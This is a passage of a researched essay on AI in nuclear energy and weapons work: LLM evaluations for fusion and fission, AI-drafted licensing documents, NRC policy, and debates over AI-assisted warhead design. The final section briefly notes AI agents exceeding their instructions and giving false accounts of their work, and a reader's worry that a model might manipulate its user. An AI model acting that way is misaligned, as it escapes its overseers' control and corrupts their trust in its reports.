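MADA's builders chose a problem that suited their tools, but specialists at a workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee tested AI on a much wider range of problems with much less preparation. On 1 May 2025, 14 teams, six working on fusion and eight on fission, had one day to try ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on their own research (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy*).

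The models were most useful at the start of a project. They summarised literature, pointed out missing experiments and suggested how to connect several physics codes. One team produced a concept paper for a fusion control model in a few hours. Another used AI-generated code to predict material degradation from measurements of sound and strain, and the predictions accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the data.

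Detailed work went badly. No team ended the day with code ready for real use. The team looking for materials that could survive inside a fusion reactor got a ranking of five known candidates but no truly new alloy. Other teams found incorrect citations and wrong values for physical quantities. Teams that needed input files for restricted simulation codes couldn't get a working one, even after much prompting.

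These findings are impressions from one day. The people who chose the problems also judged the answers, and no second group attempted the same tasks without AI. The models are also well over a year old. Some failures had little to do with ability, because the models had no access to restricted software, unpublished data or paywalled papers. An agent that works inside a laboratory, connected to the right documents and codes, has fewer of these problems. MADA and AutoSAM both take that approach. Almeldein and colleagues concluded that the models could speed up early research but could not replace experts or physics codes.

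### 250 questions about fusion

Los Alamos published a more careful test in October 2026, *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 250 questions about laser fusion and the physics behind it, and two researchers independently checked each question and its reference answer. Some questions asked for an explanation, some for a derivation or an equation, and about a quarter for a number. The team put every question to 22 models three times, for a planned total of 16,500 answers. The models had no access to the internet or the literature.

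Three language models graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. An answer with a critical error, such as the wrong equation or the wrong units, could score at most 40 out of 100, even if the final number was right. The table gives the results for the four best models and for Prospero, a model the team had trained specially for fusion.

| Model | All questions | Explanations | Numerical calculations |
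|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 58.9 |
| Inkling Small | 65.9 | 64.4 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 55.3 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 58.3 | 59.2 | 48.5 |
| Prospero | about 40 | 51.7 | 23.2 |
| Prospero before special training | about 30 | 32.3 | 18.8 |

GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra were both tested and used as judges, and staff of Nvidia, which makes Nemotron, helped to write the study. This conflict of interest is probably not serious, because neither model came first, all three judges ranked the same three models at the top in the same order, and the physicists agreed with all 30 of the judgements they checked.

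The numerical answers are the most worrying. The judges found critical errors in 58% to 71% of them, depending on the model. A physicist could have a sensible conversation about fusion with one of these models and then get a calculation with a serious mistake.

Prospero's results suggest that, for a subject with a large public literature, a good general-purpose model is a better starting point than a weak specialised one. The team trained Prospero on about 1.3 million scientific documents and roughly a million practice questions and answers. Its score rose by 10.7 points but stayed far below those of general models without this training. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Prospero began as a fairly small model. Special training may matter more for secret subjects. Radha and colleagues expect it to matter for proprietary fields, and the weapons laboratories presumably thought the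 same when they trained a shared model on their own data.

The team also gave two models a way to search the literature. Gemma 4, a smaller model, improved from 34.7 to about 49. GPT-5.4 hardly improved, so lack of access to papers probably wasn't the main cause of its mistakes.

MADA avoids part of this weakness because a physics code does the calculations, and the model only has to choose settings and interpret plots. Someone still has to notice when the code's assumptions don't fit the problem, and Radha and colleagues think an expert should do this. They recommend combining language models with scientific codes, published evidence, expert review and eventually experiments. They also warn that a high score doesn't make a model an expert and that rankings will change as models improve.

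### Designing a fission reactor

Plans for using AI in fission go beyond what the evidence so far supports. Rian Bahran, the US Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, presented them at a December 2025 symposium of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that he wants to combine AI and robotics with five decades of data on how radiation affects materials, so that researchers can find and approve new reactor materials faster. Other software would explore possible designs, produce 3D models and analyse how they might fail, "with minimal human intervention". Bahran said humans would stay in the loop, and estimated on one slide that they would intervene in less than 5% of normal plant operations.

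Prometheus is meant to turn much of this into a product. It covers reactor design, licensing, construction and operation, and aims to halve both deployment time and operating costs. Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus* page calls it a "super intelligence" platform, but uses the term as another name for AI. The project has a working prototype and plans to release a production version by March 2027.

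The laboratory also promises to measure how well each task goes without AI before introducing it, and to publish the baselines and test data so that others can check any claimed improvement. The Aires Tide announcements included no such comparison. If Prometheus keeps this promise, we should learn much more about what AI contributes. Companies that give at least 10 million dollars in cash or in kind get a seat on the board of the consortium that sets its priorities. The partners include several reactor developers, which have an interest in speed.

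### Licensing documents

The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that Everstar's tool, Gordian, had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into the format of an NRC licence application. The work took one day instead of the four to six weeks a team would normally need. The tool also listed missing information, and an expert who checked the document judged it rigorous.

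The demonstration's 208 pages were only one chapter of an application, as Nuclear News reported in *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). People had already done the safety analysis, so the tool mainly reorganised and translated their work. The department doesn't say how many errors the expert found or how long the check took. It plans to add a second AI agent to review the documents and a system to score Gordian's performance, both of which would have made the announcement more convincing.

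AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects to using AI to write safety cases at all. A safety case is a structured argument that a plant is safe, and a company writes it partly so that the people responsible for the plant will understand its risks. If a model writes it, they might not gain that understanding. The institute adds that a model can produce convincing text with small errors, that reviewers tend to trust computer output, and that checking the document carefully could take longer than writing it from scratch.

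Some of the institute's evidence is out of date, including a 2024 test in which leading models answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly and a study in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower. The argument about understanding should hold up longer because it would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. It is weaker against Gordian's demonstration, where people had already done the analysis, than against tools that write the analysis themselves. The department says Idaho and Microsoft have shown that AI models can generate engineering and safety analysis reports.

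Small errors matter in the nuclear industry because they can combine. At Three Mile Island in 1979, minor equipment failures confused operators who lacked the information and training to respond. The operators shut off their most essential safety system, and part of the core melted. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended Bahran's talk, told 404 Media she feared that small AI mistakes could cascade in a similar way, and that people could lose the knowledge they needed to step in. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now called the 5% figure "unheard of" in safety-critical systems. Guerra and Khlaaf wrote *Fission for Algorithms*, so their comments don't independently confirm its argument, but *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) raises similar concerns about unexpected failures and about operators, regulators and researchers losing their skills.

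In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in permitting. That seems too broad, because a tool that finds gaps in an application could make review safer, as long as engineers still write and understand the safety argument.

### The regulator and the push for speed

The NRC has not taken a position for or against AI. In June 2023 it began checking whether its rules were adequate for the technology. An official quoted in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) considered the rules fairly flexible, but said it was harder to verify that an AI system's behaviour could be explained. NEI Magazine has described gaps in the agency's guides, including one on tasks that the rules seem to reserve for certified professionals, such as radiation safety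 work.

In September 2026 Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said that when an applicant uses AI the agency needs to know "what it does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail" (FedScoop, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). This standard is sensible, but the agency hasn't yet turned it into detailed requirements. It expects to publish a new AI strategy within months.

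The NRC has been cautious in its own use of AI. Its main tool is a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and uses agency documents to answer staff questions, and most of its other projects were still pilots in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The NRC's strategic plan also lists reviewing licence renewals and requests to raise a reactor's power as possible uses. If applicants and reviewers came to rely on similar models, both might miss the same mistake.

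The government wants quicker licensing decisions. An executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor of any type. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules, which its chairman said would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October it finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data and analysis from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense departments.

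Critics of the October rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear that it will weaken independent civilian review. The NRC replies that applicants must still meet every requirement and that nothing in the rule allows it to skip its own review. That answers the legal worry, but reviews also depend on staff, and the agency has been losing them unusually fast. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", as FedScoop reports in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. AI could help the remaining staff find information, but it could also let companies submit long applications much faster than the staff can read them, and every decision has a deadline.

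The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, sounded more enthusiastic in Vienna, where he spoke of a "structural alliance" in which reactors power AI and AI improves reactors. Both industries would benefit, since AI companies want electricity and reactor companies want customers. His remarks show that the agency welcomes the technology, but he didn't say how much review an AI-assisted reactor should get.

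### Where civil research meets weapons work

The most important overlap between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is in the fuel. Many reactors use enriched uranium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel could enrich it further for weapons. As they run, reactors also produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel. This is why the IAEA inspects civil nuclear programmes and why governments control exports of nuclear equipment, materials, software and data. AI Now Institute describes the knowledge, technology and materials needed for power plants and for nuclear weapons as "analogous", but this overstates the similarity, since much of reactor engineering deals with things like pumps and cooling.

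Material can also move from weapons to reactors. The US government has offered energy companies plutonium from its weapons stockpile. AI Now says that Oklo, a reactor company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has access to it. Oklo is also a partner in Prometheus.

The Oak Ridge teams encountered the same overlap when they couldn't get their models to work with restricted codes. One of these codes, MCNP, descends from the Monte Carlo calculations that Los Alamos began in the 1940s and, like them, can be used for both reactors and weapons.

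Laser fusion has closer ties to the weapons programme. The National Ignition Facility, which is also used to study fusion energy, creates temperatures and pressures that otherwise occur mainly in stars and nuclear explosions. As part of stockpile stewardship, weapons scientists can use it to check parts of their physics codes without a nuclear test.

MADA has a similar background. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories wrote the paper, with funding from NNSA's simulation programme. Five of them had already published work on using machine learning to optimise shaped charges, explosives that form a jet of metal and have both military and industrial uses. None of this shows that anyone has used MADA on a warhead. Its capsule works only with an enormous laser, and the paper presents the work as clean energy research.

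The software that designed the capsule matters more here than the capsule itself. Shachar and colleagues built MADA in separate parts so that its agents could be used in other projects. The planning and job agents don't depend on what a physics code simulates, so much of the system could work on a different problem if it were connected to another code and given the relevant data.

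## Does national defence justify using AI to design weapons?

Brandon Williams, who runs the NNSA, wants AI to help design new nuclear weapons because he thinks building them faster will deter Russia and China. Others defend this kind of work by arguing that rivals will do it anyway, that AI can keep old warheads reliable without nuclear tests, or that democracies must not fall behind dictatorships. These arguments don't all justify the same uses of AI. Someone could support using AI to study how plutonium ages, for example, but oppose using it to design a new warhead.

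### Deterrence and speed

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing a potential attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. In his September 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, Williams argues that deterrence now depends on how quickly a country can respond to new threats. In his view, if the United States could quickly field a nuclear weapon tailored to any new threat, a rival would have less to gain from developing such a threat. He cites Aires Tide, the flight test vehicle, as a sign that AI can provide that speed.

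Weapons development is slow at present. In *Remarks at SW21*, a speech to a symposium on strategic weapons, Williams (2026) complained about the B61-12 bomb, whose life-extension programme began in 2008, produced its first finished bomb in 2021 and its last in 2024. Changes to another warhead took 13 years. An NNSA team now aims to cut the time it takes to field a new weapon from ten years or more to five, and to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028. The agency plans to spend 600 million dollars on AI this year.

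But these examples suggest that design did not cause the delays. Williams blames the habits of an agency that was used to looking after old weapons. His best recent success is another bomb, the B61-13, which went into production almost a year early. He credits managers who told their staff to accept more risk in the programme, and doesn't mention AI. He also lists several plants that the agency still has to finish or build before it can produce enough nuclear materials and explosives, and even a quickly designed warhead would have to wait for them.

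Williams reasonably replies that designers should choose weapons that are easy to produce. AI could help them look for such designs. The Genesis plans include this use, but nobody has publicly shown that it works for a warhead.

Even if AI makes weapons quicker to field, that may not improve deterrence much. American submarines can already retaliate after a nuclear attack, however advanced the attacker's warheads are. The argument for new weapons is therefore mostly about smaller wars. Williams wants more options for regional conflicts, where an enemy might use one small nuclear weapon and doubt that the United States would answer with a huge one. His critics can object that a weapon that is easier to threaten with is also easier to use, and he can reply that a believable threat stops the enemy from using nuclear weapons first. There is very little evidence either way, because two nuclear-armed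 powers have never fought a war in which both used these weapons.

### Is a "capabilities race" different from an arms race?

Williams says the United States is in a "capabilities race", a contest over advanced science and manufacturing, and not an arms race with Russia or China. Each side in a capabilities race tries to become better at making weapons, whether or not it makes them, whereas in an arms race each side adds weapons because the other does.

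This argument has some merit. Nobody can launch a design that exists only on a computer, and a country that can build warheads quickly may feel safe keeping fewer spares. But Williams also wants the weapons. He told the symposium that the United States should deliver them at a pace its enemies can't match and "at a scale relevant to the threat". He added that "the prize for second place is subjugation or annihilation". A Chinese planner who read the speech probably wouldn't conclude that the contest was only about manufacturing technique.

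Williams and his critics also disagree about what caused the present build-up. Williams says America's rivals present their growing arsenals as reactions to American policy, when in fact American policy is reacting to those arsenals. In his account, only the United States took a long break from modernising its nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and presidents of both parties offered to make these weapons less important, but the rivals declined.

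Historians could test this account by comparing the dates of Russian and Chinese decisions with the dates of American ones, and by studying what officials in those countries said to each other at the time. If Williams is right, American restraint was not enough to produce restraint elsewhere, but American speed might not produce it either.

### "Rivals will do it anyway"

It is difficult to tell from outside whether rivals are using AI to design weapons. Generous and colleagues, researchers at Los Alamos, guess that rivals are running large AI searches for military breakthroughs or soon will be. They point out that a country would keep any success secret, and conclude that public silence should not reassure Americans and that the United States can learn what such searches might find only by running its own. They are right about secrecy, but if we would hear nothing whether or not the searches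 existed, silence is not evidence that they exist either.

Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't always justify building. Imagine two rival countries that each choose whether to use AI to design new weapons or hold back. The table shows invented scores for one country's results, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other country has the same preferences.

| What the country wants most | Its choice | Score if the rival holds back | Score if the rival builds |
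|---|---|---|---|
| An advantage over the rival | Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| An advantage over the rival | Build | 4 | 2 |
| Restraint on both sides | Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Restraint on both sides | Build | 3 | 2 |

A country that most wants an advantage should build the weapons whether or not its rival does, because building scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and each scores 2, though each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this case the argument for building works, unless the two countries can make an agreement and punish whoever breaks it.

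If both countries most want restraint on both sides, each does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is building or holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each country would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will. A government that announces that its rival is bound to build, and builds for that reason, gives the rival a good reason to build too.

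The more a country would lose by wrongly trusting its rival, the more confidence it needs. If holding back alone were a disaster, scoring minus 10 instead of 1, the country would need to be more than 92% sure that its rival would hold back too. This is why nuclear rivals can arm against each other even when neither wants to, and why assurance is worth so much effort. Inspections might raise each side's confidence from 60% to 95%, while building another weapon would probably lower it.

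The table also assumes that a country is safer if it matches its rival's weapons. That may be false for a country whose submarines can retaliate anyway. Generous and colleagues answer that AI might help an enemy find a way to prevent retaliation. They suggest preparing many ways to strike back, including ones the United States developed but chose not to deploy. They concede that this "could invite a destabilizing arms race".

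We can't tell which game the United States and China are playing just from seeing a country build weapons, since both ambition and fear would lead it to build them. We could learn more from how each country responds to an offer of fair inspections, because a country has reason to accept if it only lacks assurance and to refuse if it wants an advantage. This test is imperfect, since a country with a small arsenal might also refuse for fear that inspectors would learn where its weapons are.

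### Why a rival can't check

Arms control has usually limited things that people can count or detect. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and instruments can detect the shock from an underground nuclear test. Design work on a computer leaves no such trace. The building looks like any other data centre, and the same machine could simulate both weather and warheads. Inspectors could ask for a record of every calculation, but that record would contain the secrets the laboratory exists to protect. The country might also have a second machine somewhere else, so even if it had held back from such work, it would find that very hard to prove.

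The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues on similar grounds that arms control does not suit AI. Treaties count weapons and set a maximum, it says, while AI is a general capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also doubt traditional arms control and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. That separation would be especially difficult for weapons laboratories, which use the same computers and many of the same programs for both.

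Proposals to pause AI development face the same difficulty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's conditions for a meaningful pause. Leading laboratories in several countries would have to agree to stop, and each would need a way to verify that the others had.

A treaty that banned AI from weapons design would therefore rest mostly on trust. But after designing a weapon, a country still has to build it, test it on a missile and deploy it, and other countries can observe many of those steps. Governments could limit deployed warheads, missile tests and nuclear test explosions instead of restricting the use of computers. A rival could still explore designs with AI, but these limits would restrict what it could do with the results.

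This only works if the later steps are slow enough for others to notice and respond. A rival that takes ten years to field a weapon gives plenty of warning, and one that takes five gives less. If AI and new manufacturing methods cut that time to months, a country could keep to every limit and still be ready to break them at short notice. Williams wants speed for deterrence, but the same speed would make his rivals' promises harder for him to trust.

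### Keeping old warheads without testing them

The mildest argument for using AI in the weapons laboratories is that it can help keep existing warheads reliable without adding to the arsenal. It could also help the United States avoid explosive tests, which other countries might copy.

However, the laboratories were managing without frontier models. Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reports the view of Marvin Adams, who ran the NNSA's weapons programmes under President Biden. He was confident that subcritical experiments, in which the nuclear material can't sustain a chain reaction, and the rest of the stewardship programme could provide the necessary information. AI might still find faults sooner or make the work cheaper, which would help more as warheads get older. Those are real benefits, but doing without AI would not make nuclear testing necessary.

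Good simulations won't necessarily prevent tests either. When American officials discussed testing in 2020, they considered both technical reasons and political ones, such as intimidating other nuclear powers during arms control talks. Simulations don't remove the political reasons. *NNSA’s Williams* (Salem, 2026) reports that Williams regards a return to testing as President Trump's decision.

The need to look after old warheads doesn't justify new ones either. Williams told the symposium that "the era of primarily emphasizing Stockpile Stewardship is over" and that the agency would now define itself mainly by production. Maintaining old warheads is little justification for a programme with that purpose. The programme might even create a new reason to test, since a warhead that differs from anything tested before 1992 would be harder to trust.

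### Should democracies lead?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believes that advanced AI could let governments repress their people permanently, and that democracies must therefore stay ahead of autocracies. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* proposes that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

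In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 100 million geniuses, and suggests that ten million of them could work on weapons research and another ten million on making drones. He thinks a nation without such AI, or three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and keeps them from adversaries. Its members would defend one another with AI, including AI-driven research, and any country that met the coalition's standards could join.

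A Current Affairs article, *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, argues that Amodei confuses autocracy with aggression, because we can't infer from how a government treats its own people whether it will attack anyone else. The article grants that AI-enabled repression in China would be disturbing, but questions why it would threaten Americans. It also notes that an AI arms race would be very profitable for Amodei's company.

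The distinction is right, though it doesn't settle whether China is aggressive. Generous and colleagues worry about a Chinese attack on Taiwan with a new AI-designed weapon, and a democracy may want to help defend a neighbour as well as itself. As for the profits, Amodei has also asked for binding regulation of companies like his own, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower improvement of the most capable models. His financial interest is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

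The bigger gap in Amodei's argument is the step from leading in AI to leading in weapons. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in the intelligence of their models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he asks how a slight advantage in AI models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. This question applies especially to warheads, because a shortage of test data and factories would slow down even a brilliant designer. A country could also follow Amodei's advice about chips and models without using those models to design nuclear weapons.

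His rule doesn't help much with that decision. The Decoder lists the four technologies that worry him: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advisers on strategy. Designing a warhead isn't on the list and probably wouldn't make a democracy more autocratic, so the rule appears to allow it. The rule protects citizens well against their own government, but it wasn't designed to address the danger to people in other countries.

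The argument about defending democracies is stronger for some conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. An interceptor that shoots down incoming drones protects people directly, the army using it can test it, and designing it faster may save lives within months. Few people in a city under attack would want their engineers to refuse help from AI. A new nuclear warhead protects people only if an enemy believes the threat to use it, and it kills enormous numbers of people if the threat fails.

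### How it looks to the other side

When a country arms to protect itself, its neighbours may feel threatened and arm too, which leaves everyone less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and the Current Affairs article complains that Amodei never mentions it in his January essay. Robert Jervis, who did much to develop the idea, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

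AI-assisted design fits Jervis's second condition well. The AI centre that Generous and colleagues propose would both examine threats and develop new military capabilities. To learn whether AI could find a way around American defences, the centre would have to look for one. A rival who knew about the search could not tell whether the Americans wanted to fix the weakness or copy the attack, and the Americans might not have decided yet.

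A fast-moving contest could also tempt a country to strike early. Generous and colleagues warn that a lead of several months in AI might confer such a large strategic advantage that a country would attack its rival's AI infrastructure to stop the rival from gaining it. They don't know how a government would respond to such an attack, because no state has made its red lines clear. They recommend norms about attacking AI infrastructure and measures to reduce misunderstanding, though they call these imperfect.

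Williams could fairly answer that weakness is dangerous too, and that an opportunistic rival will see restraint as an opening. Which danger is greater depends on the rival. Building weapons tends to deter an opportunistic country and provoke a frightened one, and the same government could include both opportunistic and frightened people.

Amodei accepts that the world's democracies can't solve this alone. The last step of his September plan is for them to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes something more definite, a United Nations process to develop verification methods that work between rivals who don't trust each other, drawing on decades of arms control. It is reasonable to start before there is a treaty to verify, since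 the work may take years.

### The value of scarce experts

Williams writes that AI also has the advantage of avoiding the shortage of engineering talent. His example is the Tallboy, a British bomb of the Second World War that buried itself deep in the ground before exploding. Its design depended on the genius of one engineer, Barnes Wallis, whereas he writes that Aires Tide did not need such an engineer.

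Using AI to make up for a shortage of weapons experts may not help people who want fewer weapons. A shortage slows a programme down, as it did at Los Alamos in the 1940s, and gives the public and other countries time to react. It also gives the experts some influence. Engineers can resign or complain to a politician, and a government that needs them has to listen. Amodei similarly argues that soldiers are more likely than a fully automated drone army to object to an illegal order. If a model did most of a design team's work, fewer people would be in a position to object.

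This brake has had limited effect. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads during the Cold War with human experts. The scarcity of experts affected the pace, but most of them were willing to do the work. Scarcity also slows everyone, including people trying to make weapons safer or get rid of them.

Tri-Valley CAREs, the group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, fears that AI will speed up weapons work while public oversight stays as slow and limited as it is now. Williams told the symposium that winning Americans' support for nuclear weapons might be the most important thing his agency does. He wants staff to explain the programme and persuade people of its value, while the group wants residents to be able to challenge it. Anyone who justifies the work as a defence of democracy has a special reason to take the group's request seriously.

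### The duty to disarm

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have a legal duty to pursue nuclear disarmament, which bears on this question. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most of the world's countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article VI commits every member to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found unanimously, in an advisory opinion, that states must also conclude disarmament negotiations.

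Article VI sets no deadline and doesn't mention weapons design. Nuclear states have long said that they can modernise their arsenals while remaining willing to negotiate. It would be hard to argue that using AI to maintain an old warhead breaks the treaty. Using AI to produce new kinds of warhead indefinitely, with no negotiations under way, is much harder to reconcile with a promise to end the arms race.

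Williams's wording has some legal importance, whether or not he intended it. If the contest with Russia and China is an arms race, Article VI plainly commits the United States to negotiate an end to it. If it is a "capabilities race", a lawyer might argue that this part of the article doesn't apply, although the duty to negotiate disarmament would remain.

The usual defence for not negotiating is that nobody can do it alone. That is true, and Russia and China have the same duty to negotiate, but a country can still show good faith by making serious offers, including on verification. Rivals' growing arsenals make those offers more urgent. Some countries without nuclear weapons may also ask why they should keep their side of the bargain if AI makes it easier for nuclear-armed countries to ignore theirs.

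### Two scientists who refused

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit them. After the war, a Boeing researcher working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a wartime report. Wiener refused in a letter that the Atlantic Monthly published in January 1947. He wrote that guided missiles would serve only to kill foreign civilians and would not protect Americans. He thought that scientists who did such work ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least.

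Wiener knew that his refusal wouldn't stop the missile. He admitted that the researcher could get the report in other ways, and called his refusal a formal protest. He was deciding what he himself would take part in, so the argument that somebody else would do the work anyway did not persuade him. One of his factual claims is no longer true, since guided missiles also shoot down aircraft and other missiles. But his main objection, that he did not want to give his work to people he thought irresponsible, did not depend on that claim.

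David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in June 1985 from a government panel studying the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to defend against Soviet missiles. Parnas had advised the US Navy for years and did not object to military work, but he objected to this project on technical grounds. The software would have to work the first time against an attack nobody could predict in detail. Engineers could not test it under realistic conditions, and they would have no time to fix it during the battle. He concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust it, and he did not expect the artificial intelligence of the time to change that.

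Wiener and Parnas, sometimes cited together as scientists who refused to build weapons, had different objections. Parnas would have been satisfied by a convincing way to test the software, whereas Wiener needed a reason to trust the people who would own the missile. Amodei's refusal to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons is closer to Parnas's. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he accepts that such weapons may prove critical for national defence but objects that today's models are not reliable enough to power them, an objection that would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

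Much of the disagreement about using AI to design weapons is also about facts. Williams's case would be weaker if factories rather than designers turned out to have caused the delays, or if Chinese planners sped up because of speeches like his, while his critics' case would be weaker if a rival had refused fair inspections and kept building. Governments could find out much more about these questions than they have.

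But evidence would not settle all of the disagreement. Williams thinks a government may threaten terrible destruction in order to prevent a war. Someone else might accept his forecasts about Russia and China and still believe that it is wrong to make that threat, or to help design the weapon behind it. The two would also disagree about how much danger a country may impose on foreigners to make its own citizens a little safer. AI makes the design cheaper and reduces the number of people needed, but it doesn't make either question easier to answer.

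## What can go wrong when the design work is delegated?

Engineers who delegate a design to an AI system also delegate some of the choices. The system can follow its instructions perfectly and still produce something dangerous, either because nobody asked about the danger or because the goal left out something important. It can also pick a design that looks good only because of a simulation error. Some AI agents have also gone beyond their instructions or given false accounts of what they did.

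### The question nobody asked

John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) is a thought experiment in which someone asks a future language model to design a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The generator works as promised. Its owner shares the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power. But the owner never asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to mention the risk. Other people eventually work out how to do it, and then anyone with a garage can build a thermonuclear weapon.

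Nobody in the story has bad intentions, and nothing malfunctions. Wentworth, who studies how to make AI systems do what people want, thinks the danger comes from the kind of problem people bring to powerful AI. A table saw is fairly safe to sell because its users can see how it might hurt them. But people want advanced AI for problems too complicated for them, where they are least likely to know which questions to ask. He also points out that nobody can take back information once it is public, so a rule that an AI may only do things people can undo would forbid most useful answers.

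One reader replied that nothing is perfectly safe, and that an argument about risk has to show that the risk is large. Wentworth answered with a story about an aircraft whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by mistake, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on its lever. Blaming the pilots would not have helped, because over enough landings somebody was bound to pull the wrong lever. He argued that a designer only has to remove a danger correctly once, but if it is left to the users, every one of them has a chance to make a mistake.

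As an illustration, if one request in 1,000 leads to a serious danger that the user misses, the chance of at least one such case is about 63% after 1,000 requests and over 99% after 5,000. The reader replied that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, as people came to understand how accidents happen. If the risk was 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never pass 2%, however long people used the technology. The total risk therefore depends a lot on how fast people learn. They can learn from small accidents, but the first accident with a published bomb design might destroy a city, and the plans would still be public afterwards.

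A human engineer could easily spend ten years on the generator without thinking about bombs either, so the ordinary methods for finding hazards ought to help. Chemical engineers, for example, go through a plant pipe by pipe and ask what would happen if each one carried too much, too little or the wrong thing. A similar review would probably have prevented the disaster in Wentworth's story, because most physicists would ask about bombs as soon as they heard the word fusion. Reviews work less well when the reviewers don't understand the design. They also take time, and a team that gets a hundred designs a week from an AI system can't give each one the attention it gave when it got one a year.

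Another reader objected that a design is not enough to make a weapon, because the builder also has to get the materials and avoid detection. A truck driver once built a copy of an early atomic bomb as a hobby, using public sources, and it was harmless because it had no nuclear fuel. The objection is a good reason to think Wentworth's story unlikely. But in the story, a bomb needs nothing harder to get than the generator does, and if that were true, getting the materials would no longer be the barrier it usually is.

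Getting materials isn't a barrier inside a weapons laboratory either, since they are already there. The staff might forget to ask how a new component would behave in a fire, or whether a cheaper way of making it would also help other countries, though nobody would forget to ask whether a design could explode.

Engineers could instead ask for one component at a time and check each before going on, which makes faulty components easier to catch. This doesn't help much with Wentworth's problem, because the possibility of turning a generator into a bomb may be apparent only from the whole machine. Splitting the work can also hide its purpose. The women who programmed ENIAC's first weapons calculation did their job well without knowing what it was for. Someone still has to examine the assembled design and ask what else it could do.

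The most promising reply is to tell the AI to volunteer any serious danger. That would have worked in the story, since Wentworth assumes the model knows about the danger. One reader would go further and have the model keep talking to the user until it is confident that the user understands and approves of the consequences for society. The same reader considered an AI that infers what its user really wants and refuses designs that conflict with those wishes, but worried that it could become too sure of its guesses or manipulate the user.

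Instructing a model to volunteer dangers has weaknesses too. Almost any machine can hurt someone, so a model that mentions every danger will produce long lists of warnings that people stop reading. The user's approval is also not the same as the public's, because a user who understands that the generator could become a bomb may want a bomb. For that reason, another reader thought the story was about misuse and that the remedy was to control who can use such a model and for what.

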